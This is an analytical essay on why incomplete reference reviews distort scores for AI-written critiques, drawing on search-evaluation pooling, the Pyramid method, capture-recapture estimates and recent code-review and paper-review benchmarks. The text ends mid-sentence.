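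Unfiltered reviews may contain a lot of mistakes. Ryu and colleagues collected about 23,000 review points on 989 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. People wrote 62 per cent of the points and GPT-5.2 wrote the rest. GPT-5.4 judged only 55 per cent of all the points to be sound. That figure is probably a little low, because points that GPT-5.4 was unsure about counted as not sound. But its ratings agreed with those of human experts about as well as the experts' ratings agreed with one another.

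This kind of error is fairly easy to fix. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of historical software bugs, has a language model audit every reference bug, prompted to look for grounds on which the record is wrong. The auditor can run the old code, but it may drop a record only if it can cite acceptable evidence, which excludes the message that came with the original fix. An audit like this removes wrong entries but doesn't add missing ones.

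### References in whole-critique scoring

Whole-critique scoring has no matches to count, so the effect of a gap depends on how the grader uses the reference.

The grader may treat an incomplete reference as a checklist. GPT-4 came close to this in the koldskål case, where every omission it listed came from the reference, in much the same order. Such a grader would rank B above A, because B covers four of the five reference points and A covers two.

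The grader may also cap scores at the reference's level. A critique that made all 20 valid points would then get about 8 out of 10, the same as a copy of the five reference points. CriticEval allows higher marks, and GPT-4-turbo's feedback on the low-quality answers averaged 8.39. But those marks don't show that finding additional faults earns credit, since GPT-4 may have been rewarding clearer wording or fuller suggestions.

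In principle, a whole-critique grader could do better than matching, because it can check A's six other points and reward them. But a single mark, such as 6 out of 10, isn't broken down by point, so a researcher can't tell whether the grader did this or adjust the mark for individual points. With point matching, a researcher can send the unmatched points to an expert later and recalculate the score.

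### Search engines and the pool

Researchers who evaluate search engines have had this problem for decades. Their test collections consist of documents, search topics and human judgements of which documents are relevant to which topics. *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2004) reports that the average collection at TREC, a series of search evaluations, has 50 topics and about 800,000 documents, far more than anyone can read. TREC therefore uses pooling, in which the organisers merge the top results from several dozen runs of the competing systems and assessors judge only that pool, usually 1,000 to 2,000 documents per topic. The standard measures count everything outside the pool as irrelevant, just as matched precision counts every unmatched point as wrong.

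To find out how much gaps matter, Buckley and Voorhees took three TREC collections, deleted judgements at random and scored the same systems again. The average scores on the standard measures fell steadily, and the rankings of the systems drifted too. Buckley and Voorhees also tried a new measure, bpref, which ignores documents that nobody has judged. For a topic with k known relevant documents, it is:

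- bpref = (1/k) × the sum, over the relevant documents, of (1 − n/k)

Here n is the number of documents judged irrelevant that the system ranked above the relevant document, counting only the first k. The experiments used a variant with 10 + k in place of k inside the sum, because some topics had only one or two relevant documents left. The variant's rankings stayed close to the originals until half the judgements were gone in the noisiest collection, and until three-quarters were gone in another. Precision among the first ten results also held up fairly well in the noisiest collection. Its agreement with the original ranking slipped early and then stayed roughly level, about as expected for a precision when judgements are missing at random.

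Bpref doesn't transfer directly to critiques. TREC's assessors record which documents are irrelevant as well as which are relevant, while a reference critique lists only good points. If a grader ignored everything unmatched, every critic with at least one match would have perfect precision, so someone has to identify the bad points. *SWE-PRBench* uses a language model to sort comments into those that match a human comment, those that are plausible but absent from the human review, and those that are fabricated. It doesn't penalise plausible comments as hallucinations. In the example, A would have two matches and six plausible points, and B would have four matches and four fabrications. Leaving out the plausible points, A's precision would be 1 and B's would be 1/2. This works only if the judge recognises B's errors, which requires the same unaided judgement that GPT-4 performed unevenly in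 Shepherd's tests.

Pooling itself transfers well. Suppose assessors check all the points that A and B made and add the valid ones to the reference. A contributes six new points and B none, so the reference now has 11. A's F1 is now 0.84 and B's is 0.42, which puts them in the right order with the right ratio. Both scores are too high because the reference still lacks nine valid points, which inflates recall.

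A pooled reference can underrate a new critic who did not contribute to it. If critic C makes eight valid points, drawn at random from V, C is exactly as good as A. On average 4.4 of those points will be in the pool, and C's F1 will be about 0.46, barely above B's. In *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues describe pooling as inherently biased against systems that did not contribute to the pool. Buckley and Voorhees had a similar worry about bpref, since a good system that finds documents for novel reasons might retrieve many that nobody has judged. For critiques, the solution is to judge each new critic's unmatched points and rescore everyone, which is less convenient than using a fixed benchmark.

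Judging only the points critics make also can't reveal issues they all missed. For *CodeReviewBench* (2026), experts judged 150 comments by 11 automated code reviewers and found that 60.7 per cent of the comments identified real issues. The experts did not review the code independently, and the paper acknowledges that the exercise can't estimate human recall.

### Several references

Summarisation had a similar problem. At the Document Understanding Conference, a yearly evaluation of summaries, judges compared each summary with a single human one. Human summaries could score as low as 0.1 and machine summaries as high as 0.5. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) proposed the Pyramid method, which starts from the idea that no single best summary exists. Annotators split several human summaries into small units of content and weight each unit by the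 number of summaries that contain it. In a set of four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing, all four said that two Libyans stood accused, so that unit has a weight of 4, and three gave the year of the indictment, so that unit has a weight of 3. A summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible for a summary with that many units.

Nenkova and Passonneau's results show how much a score can depend on the choice of reference. They took four people's summaries of news about a crisis at Philippine Airlines and scored each against the other three, which gave 0.76, 0.67, 0.59 and 0.43. Against nine summaries, the same four scored 0.52, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.63, which reverses their order. They treat differences under 0.06 as negligible, so some of the new gaps mean little, but the highest-scoring summary became the lowest. It had matched much of what the other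 three agreed on, and a wider group of writers cared more about other facts. B's lead over A could vanish in the same way.

They also ranked sets of five summaries using one to five references and compared the results with the ranking from nine references. The average rank correlation was 0.41 with one reference, 0.65 with two and 0.87 with four. They recommend using four or five references.

In the example, A and B write equally long critiques, so the one with more matches has higher precision, recall and F1. B starts with four matches and A with two. If more reviewers each list five random points from V, B gains no matches because it has no other valid points, while each of A's six unmatched valid points has a one-in-four chance of being on any new list. A can expect 3.5 matches with one more reviewer and 4.6 with two, which is more than B's four.

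Pyramid weights slow this down, because every point on the first reviewer's list keeps that reviewer's vote. In total weight, A trails B by 4 to 5 with two reviewers, ties at 6 with three and leads by 8 to 7 with four. This drawback of using agreement to measure importance is probably acceptable for summaries, where a fact that everybody includes is likely to be central. It is less clearly acceptable for criticism, because if only one reviewer notices that a proof fails, the Pyramid method would give the most important fault a weight of 1.

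The method also gives no weight to content that none of the references contain, so adding references narrows the gap without closing it. Nenkova and Passonneau counted 34 to 40 distinct units in four 100-word summaries and about 60 in ten. The reviewers have to be independent, because four people who edit the same GPT-4 draft will mostly share its omissions, which makes them closer to one reviewer than to four for this purpose.

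### Dropping precision

A benchmark can leave out precision if unmatched points make it unreliable. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of automated code review, reports only how many reference findings each reviewer recovers. Its references describe the defects that a known repair fixes, so a comment about something else may still be valid. Some of these comments may also be wrong, and the results don't measure that noise.

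Random gaps in the reference don't distort recall, so recall is the right measure to keep if the gaps are random. In the example they aren't, and B still beats A on recall, 0.80 to 0.40. Dropping precision can't change the order of two equally long critiques, because the number of matches decides both measures. It also removes the penalty for padding. A critic that wrote 100 points, including all 20 valid ones, would have perfect recall, but its reader would have to sort through 80 false alarms. Limiting the number of points would reduce padding, but the score would still favor critiques that resemble the reference.

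Ryu and colleagues keep precision but have a model judge it against the paper, and they use the reference only for recall. This removes the penalty for valid unmatched points, and a model they trained with matched precision did worse. In the example, their method gives A an F1 of 0.57 and B an F1 of 0.62. The scores are far closer than before, but B still wrongly ranks above A because its recall is still inflated. Their reference sets are partly pooled, with GPT-5.2's points added to cover concerns that people might miss, and contain about six sound and substantive points per paper after filtering. Ryu and colleagues say that neither people nor GPT-5.2 can list every valid concern and that their recall measures coverage of known ones.

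### Estimating how many valid points there are

Biologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake catch and tag some, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have tags. The same trick can estimate the size of V. If one reviewer makes n1 valid points, another makes n2, and m points are on both lists, then:

- Estimated size of V = n1 × n2 ÷ m

The first reviewer's list serves as a sample of V, and the second reviewer found m of its n1 points. If those n1 points were no easier or harder to find than the rest of V, the second reviewer found the same fraction of V as a whole. So n2 divided by the size of V should be about m divided by n1.

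In the example, the reference contains five points, A makes eight valid ones, and two appear in both. The estimated size of V is 5 × 8 ÷ 2 = 20, which is correct. The reference therefore contains a quarter of V, and dividing A's matched precision of 0.25 by a quarter gives 1, its true judged precision.

The reference author and B share four points, so the estimate from this pair is 5 × 4 ÷ 4 = 5, and the reference looks complete. But B is so similar to the author that its list gives almost no information about what the author missed. Dividing B's matched precision by a quarter, the coverage estimated from A's list, gives 2. Precision can't be greater than 1, so a result above 1 is a useful warning that the critic's matches are not random.

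The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently, that all valid points are equally easy to find, that both lists contain only valid points and that someone has matched them correctly. Each assumption can fail:

| What goes wrong | Effect on the counts | Estimate of V |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers share interests, training or a draft | m too high | Too low |
| Some faults are much easier to spot than others | m too high | Too low |
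| The grader matches points that really differ | m too high | Too low |
| The reviewers divide the work between them | m too low | Too high |
| The grader misses a match because the wording differs | m too low | Too high |
| One reviewer's list includes wrong points of its own | n1 or n2 too high | Too high |

Uneven difficulty makes the estimate too low even when the reviewers work independently. Suppose each reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of spotting each of four obvious faults and a 10 per cent chance of spotting each of the other 16. On average each reviewer finds 5.2 faults and they share 3.4, so the formula gives about 8 faults instead of 20. Most real work has both obvious and subtle faults, so estimates from careful reviewers will probably be too low, and references even less complete than the formula suggests.

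Short lists also make the estimate unstable. If A and the reference writer had shared one point, the estimate would have been 40, and with three it would have been about 13. With none, it would have been undefined. Experts who review the same work often share few points, so a benchmark would need totals over many items to get a steadier estimate.

Planted errors can test the formula because the size of V is known. *When Does a Second Model Help?* has records of which planted errors each review session caught, so a researcher could apply the formula to pairs of sessions and see how far each estimate is from the true number. Pairs of sessions with the same model would probably give the lowest estimates.

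## Benchmarks that take their references from real reviews

CriticEval paid annotators to edit GPT-4's drafts. Other benchmarks use criticism that experts have already written as part of their work. When a programmer proposes a change to a shared software project (a pull request), other engineers comment on it before the project accepts, or merges, it. Some scientific journals and conferences publish their reviewers' reports. These reviews cost almost nothing to collect, and people wrote them for readers who needed them.

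Real reviews record only what one reviewer chose to mention. An engineer may skip a fault because a colleague has already raised it, because time is short, or because it isn't worth an argument. Nobody asked these reviewers to list every fault, so a point's absence from a review is weak evidence against it.

### What collected comments contain

Tufano, Dabić and colleagues (2024), in *Code Review Automation*, examined three systems that imitate human code reviewers. The systems' developers counted a generated comment as correct only if it was identical to the human one. By that rule, one system, CodeReviewer, got none of 1,611 comments right. But where an engineer wrote "Use IOUtils instead", CodeReviewer wrote "Can we use Guava's IOUtils here?", which asks for the same change.

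The team read 2,291 test items by hand and discarded about 25 per cent as unusable, although the datasets had already been cleaned automatically. In 281 items, a person could not work out what the comment was about. In another 182, the reviewer asked for no change, as in "Awesome work so far, Eli!" In 74, the programmer had edited the code without addressing the comment. A comment such as "ah, ok, that would be clearer" probably made sense to the two people talking, but it is useless as a reference.

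*SWE-PRBench* cites this study for the claim that 25 to 32 per cent of entries in existing code-review datasets are low quality. The study's overall figure is 25 per cent. The 32 per cent probably comes from CodeReviewer's comment-writing test, where the team discarded 132 of 412 items. The same calculation gives 16 and 29 per cent for the other two systems, so the amount of noise varies considerably by dataset.

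Tufano and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to review the code in 150 items and checked whether its review contained the human reviewer's comment. It did in 19 (13 per cent). They found most of ChatGPT's comments meaningful, but these often missed or contradicted the human reviewer's point. In one case the reviewer objected to a change in the importance level of a log message, and ChatGPT approved of the change. Under this measure, a review that makes only sensible comments about other issues counts as a failure.

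One possible test of a comment's quality is whether the programmer acted on it, but this is hard to detect automatically. *Exploring the Advances in Identifying Useful Code Review Comments* (2023) describes a dataset from Google's Chromium project, whose creators labelled comments using the "Done" button that programmers click after dealing with a comment. When they inspected 2,047 comments that this method had labelled as ignored, they kept only 800 as correctly labelled.

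### How filtering changes the test

Removing the noise also changes what a benchmark measures. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025), which contains 601 items from 70 Python projects, reasonably excludes items with praise or indecipherable remarks. It also excludes items in which a reviewer only asked for tests, documentation or an explanation, because such requests rarely change the code under review. But a missing test is a fault, and a reviewer who asks what some code does is often politely saying that it is confusing. If a model asks for a test in one of the remaining items, no reference comment is likely to match. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model finds faults that lead to a code change, which is only part of a reviewer's job.

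*DeepCRCEval* (2024) inspected benchmark comments and similarly concluded that questions are less effective than statements. It also found that comments depending on the rest of the file are hard to use when the dataset supplies only a snippet. Those comments may have taken the most expertise to write.

Another approach is to rewrite the comments. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) rewrites the comments in the largest public code-review dataset and drops the irrelevant ones. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) also uses a language model to curate this dataset, which it reports has 176,613 comments in nine programming languages. Clearer references are easier to match, but a model that rewrites them may add its own emphasis, which is the problem CriticEval has with GPT-4's drafts.

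### SWE-PRBench

Deepak Kumar, an independent researcher, released *SWE-PRBench* in March 2026. He kept the engineers' comments unedited and relied on choosing good pull requests. He first scored software projects out of 100 and dropped those below 60. Up to 30 of the points were for the share of substantive human comments in a project's recent pull requests. A comment counts as substantive if a person wrote it, it has at least ten words, and it refers to code or contains certain keywords. One reviewer in Tufano and colleagues' data wrote only "wrong formula", which would fail this test despite pointing out a real error.

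Kumar then collected about 3,000 pull requests and applied ten filters, which left 700. Each of these had been merged, changed more than documentation and tests, and had at least two substantive human comments. He removed automated updates and any pull request in which AI reviewers had written more than 30 per cent of the comments. He recognised AI reviewers by their account names, or by comments with several headings, tables or stock phrases. A short paragraph that an engineer had pasted from a chatbot would probably get past this filter. Finally, he scored the 700 on the depth of the discussion, the complexity of the change and similar features, and kept 350, from 65 projects. The references therefore come from unusually detailed reviews of changes that were good enough to accept.

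Eight models reviewed a sample of 100 of these pull requests. In the basic setting, each model saw a short summary and the diff. Two other settings added surrounding code and outlines of the tests. The prompt asked for four to six issues. GPT-5.2 then judged each comment as confirmed, plausible or fabricated. A confirmed comment must raise the same problem as a human reviewer did, in the same part of the code, and call for the same kind of change.

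After this one-to-one matching, a second pass compares the leftover comments by embedding similarity, a measure of how close two sentences are in meaning. A pair needs a score of 0.30 to match, and being about the same file adds 0.15. Two comments about the same file therefore need a similarity of only 0.15, which may let in some false matches.

To check the judge, Kumar relabelled 30 of its decisions without seeing its labels and agreed with 25. This gives a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With so few decisions, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.55 to 0.95. Claude Sonnet 4.6 relabelled 127 comments from ten pull requests and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 78.7 per cent, a kappa of 0.616. These checks are reasonable evidence that the judge applies the labels consistently, but they don't test whether the human comments cover the faults in the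 code.

According to the abstract, the models detected 15 to 31 per cent of the issues people had raised. In the results table, the range for the basic setting is narrower, from 21 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 31 per cent for DeepSeek V3. Between 19 and 42 per cent of the models' comments were fabricated. Every model scored lower overall with the extra context than with the diff alone.

### What a plausible comment costs

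Although *SWE-PRBench* doesn't count plausible comments as fabricated, they can still lower the overall score, which is:

- Score = 0.40 × recall + 0.25 × precision + 0.15 × alignment + 0.10 × actionability + 0.05 × efficiency − 0.25 × fabrication − 0.15 × redundancy − 0.10 × excess

Efficiency is the confirmed share of all the model's comments. The excess penalty applies when more than 70 per cent of the comments are plausible. Suppose a model makes one confirmed comment and then adds four plausible ones. Efficiency falls from 1 to 0.2, which lowers the score by 0.04. The plausible share is 80 per cent, and if the penalty equals the amount above the threshold, it lowers the score by another 0.01. The total loss of 0.05 is substantial, because the best model averaged only 0.153. The loss could be much larger, because Kumar doesn't define precision. If precision also counts plausible comments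 as misses, the four plausible comments lower the score by a further 0.20.

The detection rate avoids this problem because it is a recall.

### A missing second engineer

Kumar concludes that AI code review is far below human expert performance. To show this, he would need human experts' scores on the same test. The engineers who wrote the reference comments would get 100 per cent, because the test compares all reviews with their comments, and no other engineer reviewed the pull requests.

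Kumar acknowledges that he has no human baseline. He estimates a gap of 20 to 40 percentage points by assuming that a second reviewer would find 50 to 70 per cent of the issues, a figure he attributes to Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 paper on the expectations and outcomes of code review. That paper did not use this benchmark's pull requests, prompts or matching rules.

Some features of the test would lower a human reviewer's score too. GPT-4o-mini wrote about four comments per review in the sample that Claude relabelled. Kumar's example of a rich pull request has 25 human comments, so a reviewer who makes six points can match at most 24 per cent of them. Pull requests with more comments count for more in the overall score. Each is weighted by the logarithm of one more than its number of human comments, so one with 25 comments counts about 2.4 times as much as one with three. The models also saw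 at most four of the changed files, while the median pull request in the dataset changes six.

The existing comments can't easily supply the missing human baseline, because reviewers on the same pull request can usually read one another's comments and have little reason to repeat them. Their overlap would be misleadingly low. A fair test would give another engineer the same material as the models, hide the existing comments, and ask for four to six issues.

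Without that test, the 15 to 31 per cent shows that a team relying on one of these models alone would have missed most of what its engineers raised. Readers can also use the figures to compare models, if no model shares the engineers' habits more than the others do. The figures don't show whether another engineer would have done better, and they show little about current models, since GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, for example, date from 2024.

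### An early human baseline

More than two years earlier, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had included a human baseline in a study of scientific papers, *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* They collected 8,745 reviews of 3,096 accepted papers from 15 Nature-family journals, and about 6,500 reviews of 1,709 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. GPT-4 wrote feedback on each paper after reading up to the first 6,500 tokens (word fragments), which covered the average ICLR paper but only about half of the average Nature-family paper.

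GPT-4 then listed the criticisms in each review and matched them across reviews, rating every match for similarity from 5 to 10. The researchers kept only matches rated 7 or higher, because GPT-4 accepted matches too leniently below that. When three of the researchers labelled 12,035 pairs of criticisms by hand, they agreed with 78 per cent of GPT-4's matches, and GPT-4 had found 88 per cent of the matches they identified.

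The main measure is the hit rate, the share of one critic's points that match a point in another's review. For a model, this is matched precision against a single reviewer. For the human comparison, the researchers used only as many of a reviewer's points as GPT-4 had made about the same paper.

| Comparison | Nature family | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's points that match a given reviewer's | 30.85% | 39.23% |
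| One reviewer's points that match another's | 28.58% | 35.25% |
| GPT-4's points that match at least one reviewer's | 57.55% | 77.18% |
| GPT-4's points about a different paper that match a given reviewer's | 0.43% | 3.91% |

The last row shows that GPT-4's matches didn't come from remarks that would suit any paper. The third row shows how much the score rises when there are more reviewers to match.

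Only about 30 per cent of one expert's points also appeared in another's review. This figure is also a recall, because if we count each pair of reviewers in both directions, the average share of A's points found by B equals the average share of B's points found by A. (Limiting the number of points breaks this symmetry, but Liang and colleagues report similar results without the limit.) A second expert would therefore recover around 30 per cent of the first one's criticisms, about the same share as the best models recovered in *SWE-PRBench*. Code and papers may differ, since a bug is easier to agree on than a weakness in an argument, but 30 per cent is not obviously a poor result.

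The same figure also gives a rough estimate of how much a review misses. By the fish-tagging formula, a Nature-family review covers about 29 per cent of the valid points, and the true share is probably lower, because some faults are easy for everyone to spot. A critic that made only valid points might then have a matched precision of only about 0.29 against one reviewer. GPT-4's 0.31 could mean that nearly all its points were valid, or that it concentrated on the obvious ones.

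GPT-4 made 11 per cent of the points raised by only one Nature-family reviewer, 21 per cent of those raised by two, and 32 per cent of those raised by three or more. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 recognises major issues, but it could equally mean that GPT-4 finds the issues that are easiest to notice.

GPT-4's feedback also differed from the reviewers' in emphasis. On the ICLR papers, it covered the implications of the research about seven times as often as the reviewers' comments did, and novelty about one-eleventh as often. It included requests for experiments on more datasets twice as often, while reviewers were nearly seven times as likely to request ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. Because of these differences, GPT-4 could not have replaced the reviewers, even though its comments matched theirs as often as theirs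 matched one another's.

Nobody in this study checked GPT-4's unmatched points against the papers, as experts did in later work on Nature-family reviews. The researchers did let 308 scientists try the system on their own papers, and 65.3 per cent thought that it raised perspectives that people had overlooked or underemphasised, at least to some extent. One participant wrote that GPT-4 had suggested a visualisation and raised data privacy, both of which the human reviewers had missed. Both suggestions would count as misses in the hit rate. These volunteers were probably keener on AI than most scientists, and they gave impressions rather than checking each point.

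### Paper-review benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Later benchmarks also use published reviews, but they treat points that match nothing in very different ways. The table includes the earlier benchmarks for comparison:

| Source | Reference | Effect of a valid unmatched point | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Each human review in turn | Lowers the hit rate | 29% and 35% against another reviewer |
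| *SWE-PRBench* | All the human comments on a pull request | Lowers the overall score slightly or more, but not the detection rate | None |
| *Beyond Rating* | All reviews for precision, one for recall | Lowers precision | None |
| *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* | One reviewer's remarks on novelty, rewritten by GPT-4.1 | Apparently none | 65% and 63% against another reviewer |
| *PRISM* | Human and model criticisms that a judge accepts | Joins the reference | 31% of critical flaws |

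*Beyond Rating* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. It keeps only reviews by confident reviewers and drops papers whose ratings have a variance above 1.5. This limit is strict enough to exclude a paper rated 5, 6 and 8 out of 10, which has a variance of 1.56. The filtering removes careless reviews, but it also removes many papers on which good reviewers disagree, where a single reviewer is least likely to have raised all the valid points.

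A language model splits each review into small claims and decides which ones match. Precision is the share of the evaluated model's claims that match any reviewer's. Recall is calculated against each reviewer separately, and only the highest score counts, because the researchers think one review shouldn't be expected to cover everyone's concerns. Using the highest score favours short reference reviews. If a model matches two of the six weaknesses one reviewer lists and the only weakness another lists, its recall is 1.

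GPT-5.2 had a recall of 0.42 on weaknesses, one of the highest, and a precision of 0.19, the joint lowest. An older model, Llama-3.1-70B, had a recall of 0.16 and a precision of 0.26. Li and colleagues attribute the leading models' low precision to broader and more detailed critiques, and call this a reasonable trade-off. They may be right, but they did not check whether the unmatched four-fifths of GPT-5.2's claims were sound. They also give no human score, so it's hard to tell whether 0.19 is low. In 2023, 77 per cent of GPT-4's points matched those of at least one ICLR reviewer. Since GPT-5.2 is surely not a much worse critic than GPT-4, most of the difference must come from how the two studies split and match the points.

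Li and colleagues support their measure by showing that models with higher recall on weaknesses also predict the reviewers' ratings more accurately (recall and rating error have a correlation of −0.781). But both recall and rating accuracy measure resemblance to the reviewers, so the correlation can't show that the matched weaknesses are the important ones.

*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) covers only judgements of novelty. An annotator picked out the sentences about novelty from reviews of 182 ICLR submissions, and GPT-4.1 combined them into a coherent assessment, which became the reference. A system built on GPT-4.1 then searched the literature and wrote its own assessment. GPT-4.1 also judged whether this assessment made the same points as the reference and reached the same conclusion. The system matched the reviewers' reasoning 86.5 per cent of the time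 and their conclusion 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 65.1 and 62.8 per cent for another human reviewer of the same paper.

A system that agrees with reviewers more than they agree with one another may be a better reviewer, but there are other explanations. The scoring doesn't seem to penalise extra points, so a thorough assessment has more chances to match. Afzal and colleagues suggest that when reviewers focus on different aspects, their system can partly agree with each. They had also studied the reviews of the same 182 papers when writing the system's instructions. With the same underlying model, a simple prompt matched the reviewers' reasoning 39.3 per cent of the time, and instructions modelled on the reviewers' habits raised this to 80.0 per cent. The new instructions may have improved the system's judgements of novelty, or only made them look more like these reviewers'.

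The system's lead was smaller when people compared the assessments. Three doctoral students, shown two assessments side by side, preferred the system's to a human reviewer's in 36 per cent of cases and called a tie in 41 per cent. This suggests the system was about as good as the reviewers, or slightly better.

*PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) adds valid unmatched points to the reference. It uses 600 papers from the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, extracts the flaws named in human and model reviews, checks each against the paper and discards the invalid ones. The rest form a pool of critical and minor flaws, and each reviewer's recall is the share of the pool that the reviewer found. This pooling method comes from search evaluation.

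Human reviewers found 31.1 per cent of the critical flaws. Of the five automated reviewers, Reviewer2 found the most, at 64.4 per cent, and the others found between 19.7 and 34.9 per cent. Reviewer2 leads partly because every point that the judge accepts from a system is added to the pool and counts as found by that system. A reviewer that makes many acceptable points will therefore have high recall even if few of them matter. Recall also doesn't penalise wrong points, which Phan and colleagues report separately.

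They also found that people named significantly more critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, while the automated systems showed no such difference. They consider this the strongest evidence that the systems fall short of human judgement. But conferences base their decisions largely on the human reviews, so a paper whose reviewers found critical flaws was more likely to be rejected.

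The method depends on the judge's ability to reject bad points. The judge rejected as invalid about 3.6 per cent of the flaws Reviewer2 raised and 16.2 per cent of those from CycleReviewer, the least accurate system. It found no invalid critical flaws from any reviewer, human or automated. This is hard to believe, given that only 55 per cent of the ICLR review points in Ryu and colleagues' study passed as sound. Their standard was stricter, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

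Phan and colleagues checked the judge with 15 senior researchers, who rated the same flaws on 25 papers. The experts and the judge agreed on 78.2 per cent of the validity ratings, and the judge's F1 for the label "valid" was 0.880. These figures look reassuring separately, but not together. If a is the share of flaws that both called valid and d is the share on which they disagreed, then:

- F1 = 2a ÷ (2a + d)

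Here d is 0.218. If all the agreement was on valid flaws, a is 0.782 and F1 is 0.878, almost exactly the reported figure. If the judge and the experts had often agreed that a flaw was invalid, a would have been smaller and F1 clearly lower. So they almost never rejected the same flaw, and the check provides hardly any evidence that the judge can recognise an invalid one.

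## What experts find when they judge each point on its own

Liang and colleagues counted how many of GPT-4's points matched a human reviewer's, but nobody checked the unmatched points against the papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists did this kind of checking, spending 469 hours rating 2,960 critique points from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They rated human and AI points by the same rules, so the results also show how many mistakes a reference built from real reviews would contain.

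### How the scientists rated the points

The papers cover the physical, biological and health sciences, and 73 of the 82 appeared in *Nature Communications*. Each has published reviewers' reports and a public copy of the manuscript as it was before review, so the AI reviewers could read the same version as the human reviewers. Kim and colleagues took the first-round reports of up to three reviewers per paper and split them by hand into points.

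GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro then reviewed the same manuscripts. They worked as agents that could open files, run the papers' code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. The models were prompted to make at most five points, leave out minor issues and support each point with quotations, and were warned that experts would check the claims. The AI reviews had 4.2 points on average and the human reviews 8.8.

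A scientist from the paper's field answered up to three questions about each point:

- **Correctness:** Is the main point correct and clearly stated? The scientist had to answer no if there was any slight doubt.
- **Significance:** If the point is correct, is it significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example), or so minor that the review would be better without it?
- **Evidence:** If the point is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer support it well enough?

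A point that is correct, significant and well supported counts as fully positive. In the school report example, the remark about the price would count as correct, but might not count as significant if the rater thought a report on reading scores needn't discuss costs.

### Human and AI points compared

After rating the points on a paper, the scientist chose its best and worst human reviewers. The table shows averages that weight each paper equally. The significance score runs from 0 to 2 and covers only correct points.

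| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Sufficient evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human on fully positive points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009), though the true gap could plausibly be from 3 to 20 percentage points. Claude and Gemini had smaller leads, which could easily be due to chance. All three models made more mistakes than the top-rated human but made up for them with more significant points.

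The five-point limit probably helped the models, although Kim and colleagues call it a stricter bar for AI. It's easier to get a high percentage with a short list of major issues than with a long list that includes typos. The instruction to quote evidence helped too, since nobody had asked the human reviewers for quotations. The top-rated humans received 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 received 259, so an author would have got about twice as many useful points from the best human reviewer. A fairer test would compare the models' points with each person's five most important ones, but nobody ranked the human points.

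The scientists' overall impressions were less favourable to the models than the percentages. They thought GPT-5.2's review was at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6 per cent of assessments, compared with about 30 per cent for each of the other two models. The rating sheet labelled the AI reviews, which could have influenced the scientists' judgement in either direction.

### Mistakes in the human reviews

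The scientists marked 6.4 per cent of the top-rated reviewers' points as not correct, and 14.0 per cent of the lowest-rated reviewers' points. Across both groups, the rate was just under 10 per cent. The rates implied by the table above are higher, at 7.7 and 20.9 per cent, because they weight short and long reviews equally.

They judged another 20 per cent of these reviewers' points to be correct but so minor that the review would be better without them. So about 30 per cent of an unfiltered reference would be wrong, unclear or not worth saying, and a critic that left those points out would lose recall.

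The individual labels are less reliable than these averages. A second scientist rated the 908 points on 27 of the papers, and the two agreed on correctness 85.8 per cent of the time. Most points are correct, so two raters who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would agree about 80 per cent of the time. Both scientists rejected 36 points, and on another 129 only one of them did. A "not correct" label therefore often reflects doubts that another expert would not have shared. They agreed less about significance, choosing the same one of the three levels 59.9 per cent of the time.

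Some "correct" labels are also tentative. On one paper, a scientist wrote beside several AI points that the criticism seemed reasonable but that they were not an expert in the analysis. The other 55 papers had a single rater, so no second rater could catch mistakes.

### Two measures of overlap

Kim and colleagues also compared the points that different reviewers made about the same paper. Two points match if they concern the same part of the paper and make the same criticism of it. If one reviewer wants error bars in Figure 2 and another wants clearer colours, their points don't match.

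GPT-5.4 decided whether the points matched in each of about 65,000 pairs. On 164 pairs with known answers, it missed 9 of the 70 real matches and accepted 3 of the 94 non-matches. The published figures include a correction for these error rates.

The results use two measures that look similar but are very different:

- **Recovery** is the share of one reviewer's points that another reviewer also made. It is the same as reference recall, with the first reviewer's list as the reference.
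- **The pair rate** takes every possible pairing of a point from one review with a point from the other, and gives the share of pairings that match.

Suppose two reviewers write nine points each and have two in common. Recovery is 2/9, or 22 per cent. But there are 81 possible pairings, so the pair rate is 2/81, or 2.5 per cent.

| Comparison | Recovery of a human's points | Pair rate |
|---|---|---|
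| Human and human | 25.8% | 3.4% |
| AI and human | 27.1% | 5.1% |
| Three AIs together and human | 46.3% | Not applicable |
| AI and a different AI | Not reported | 20.9% |

The paper's introduction gives pair rates of 3.1 per cent for two humans and 21.0 per cent for two AIs. The figures in the table come from the detailed results.

It's tempting to conclude that AI reviewers overlap six times as much as human reviewers, but part of this gap comes from the length of the reviews. If each point matches at most one other, then:

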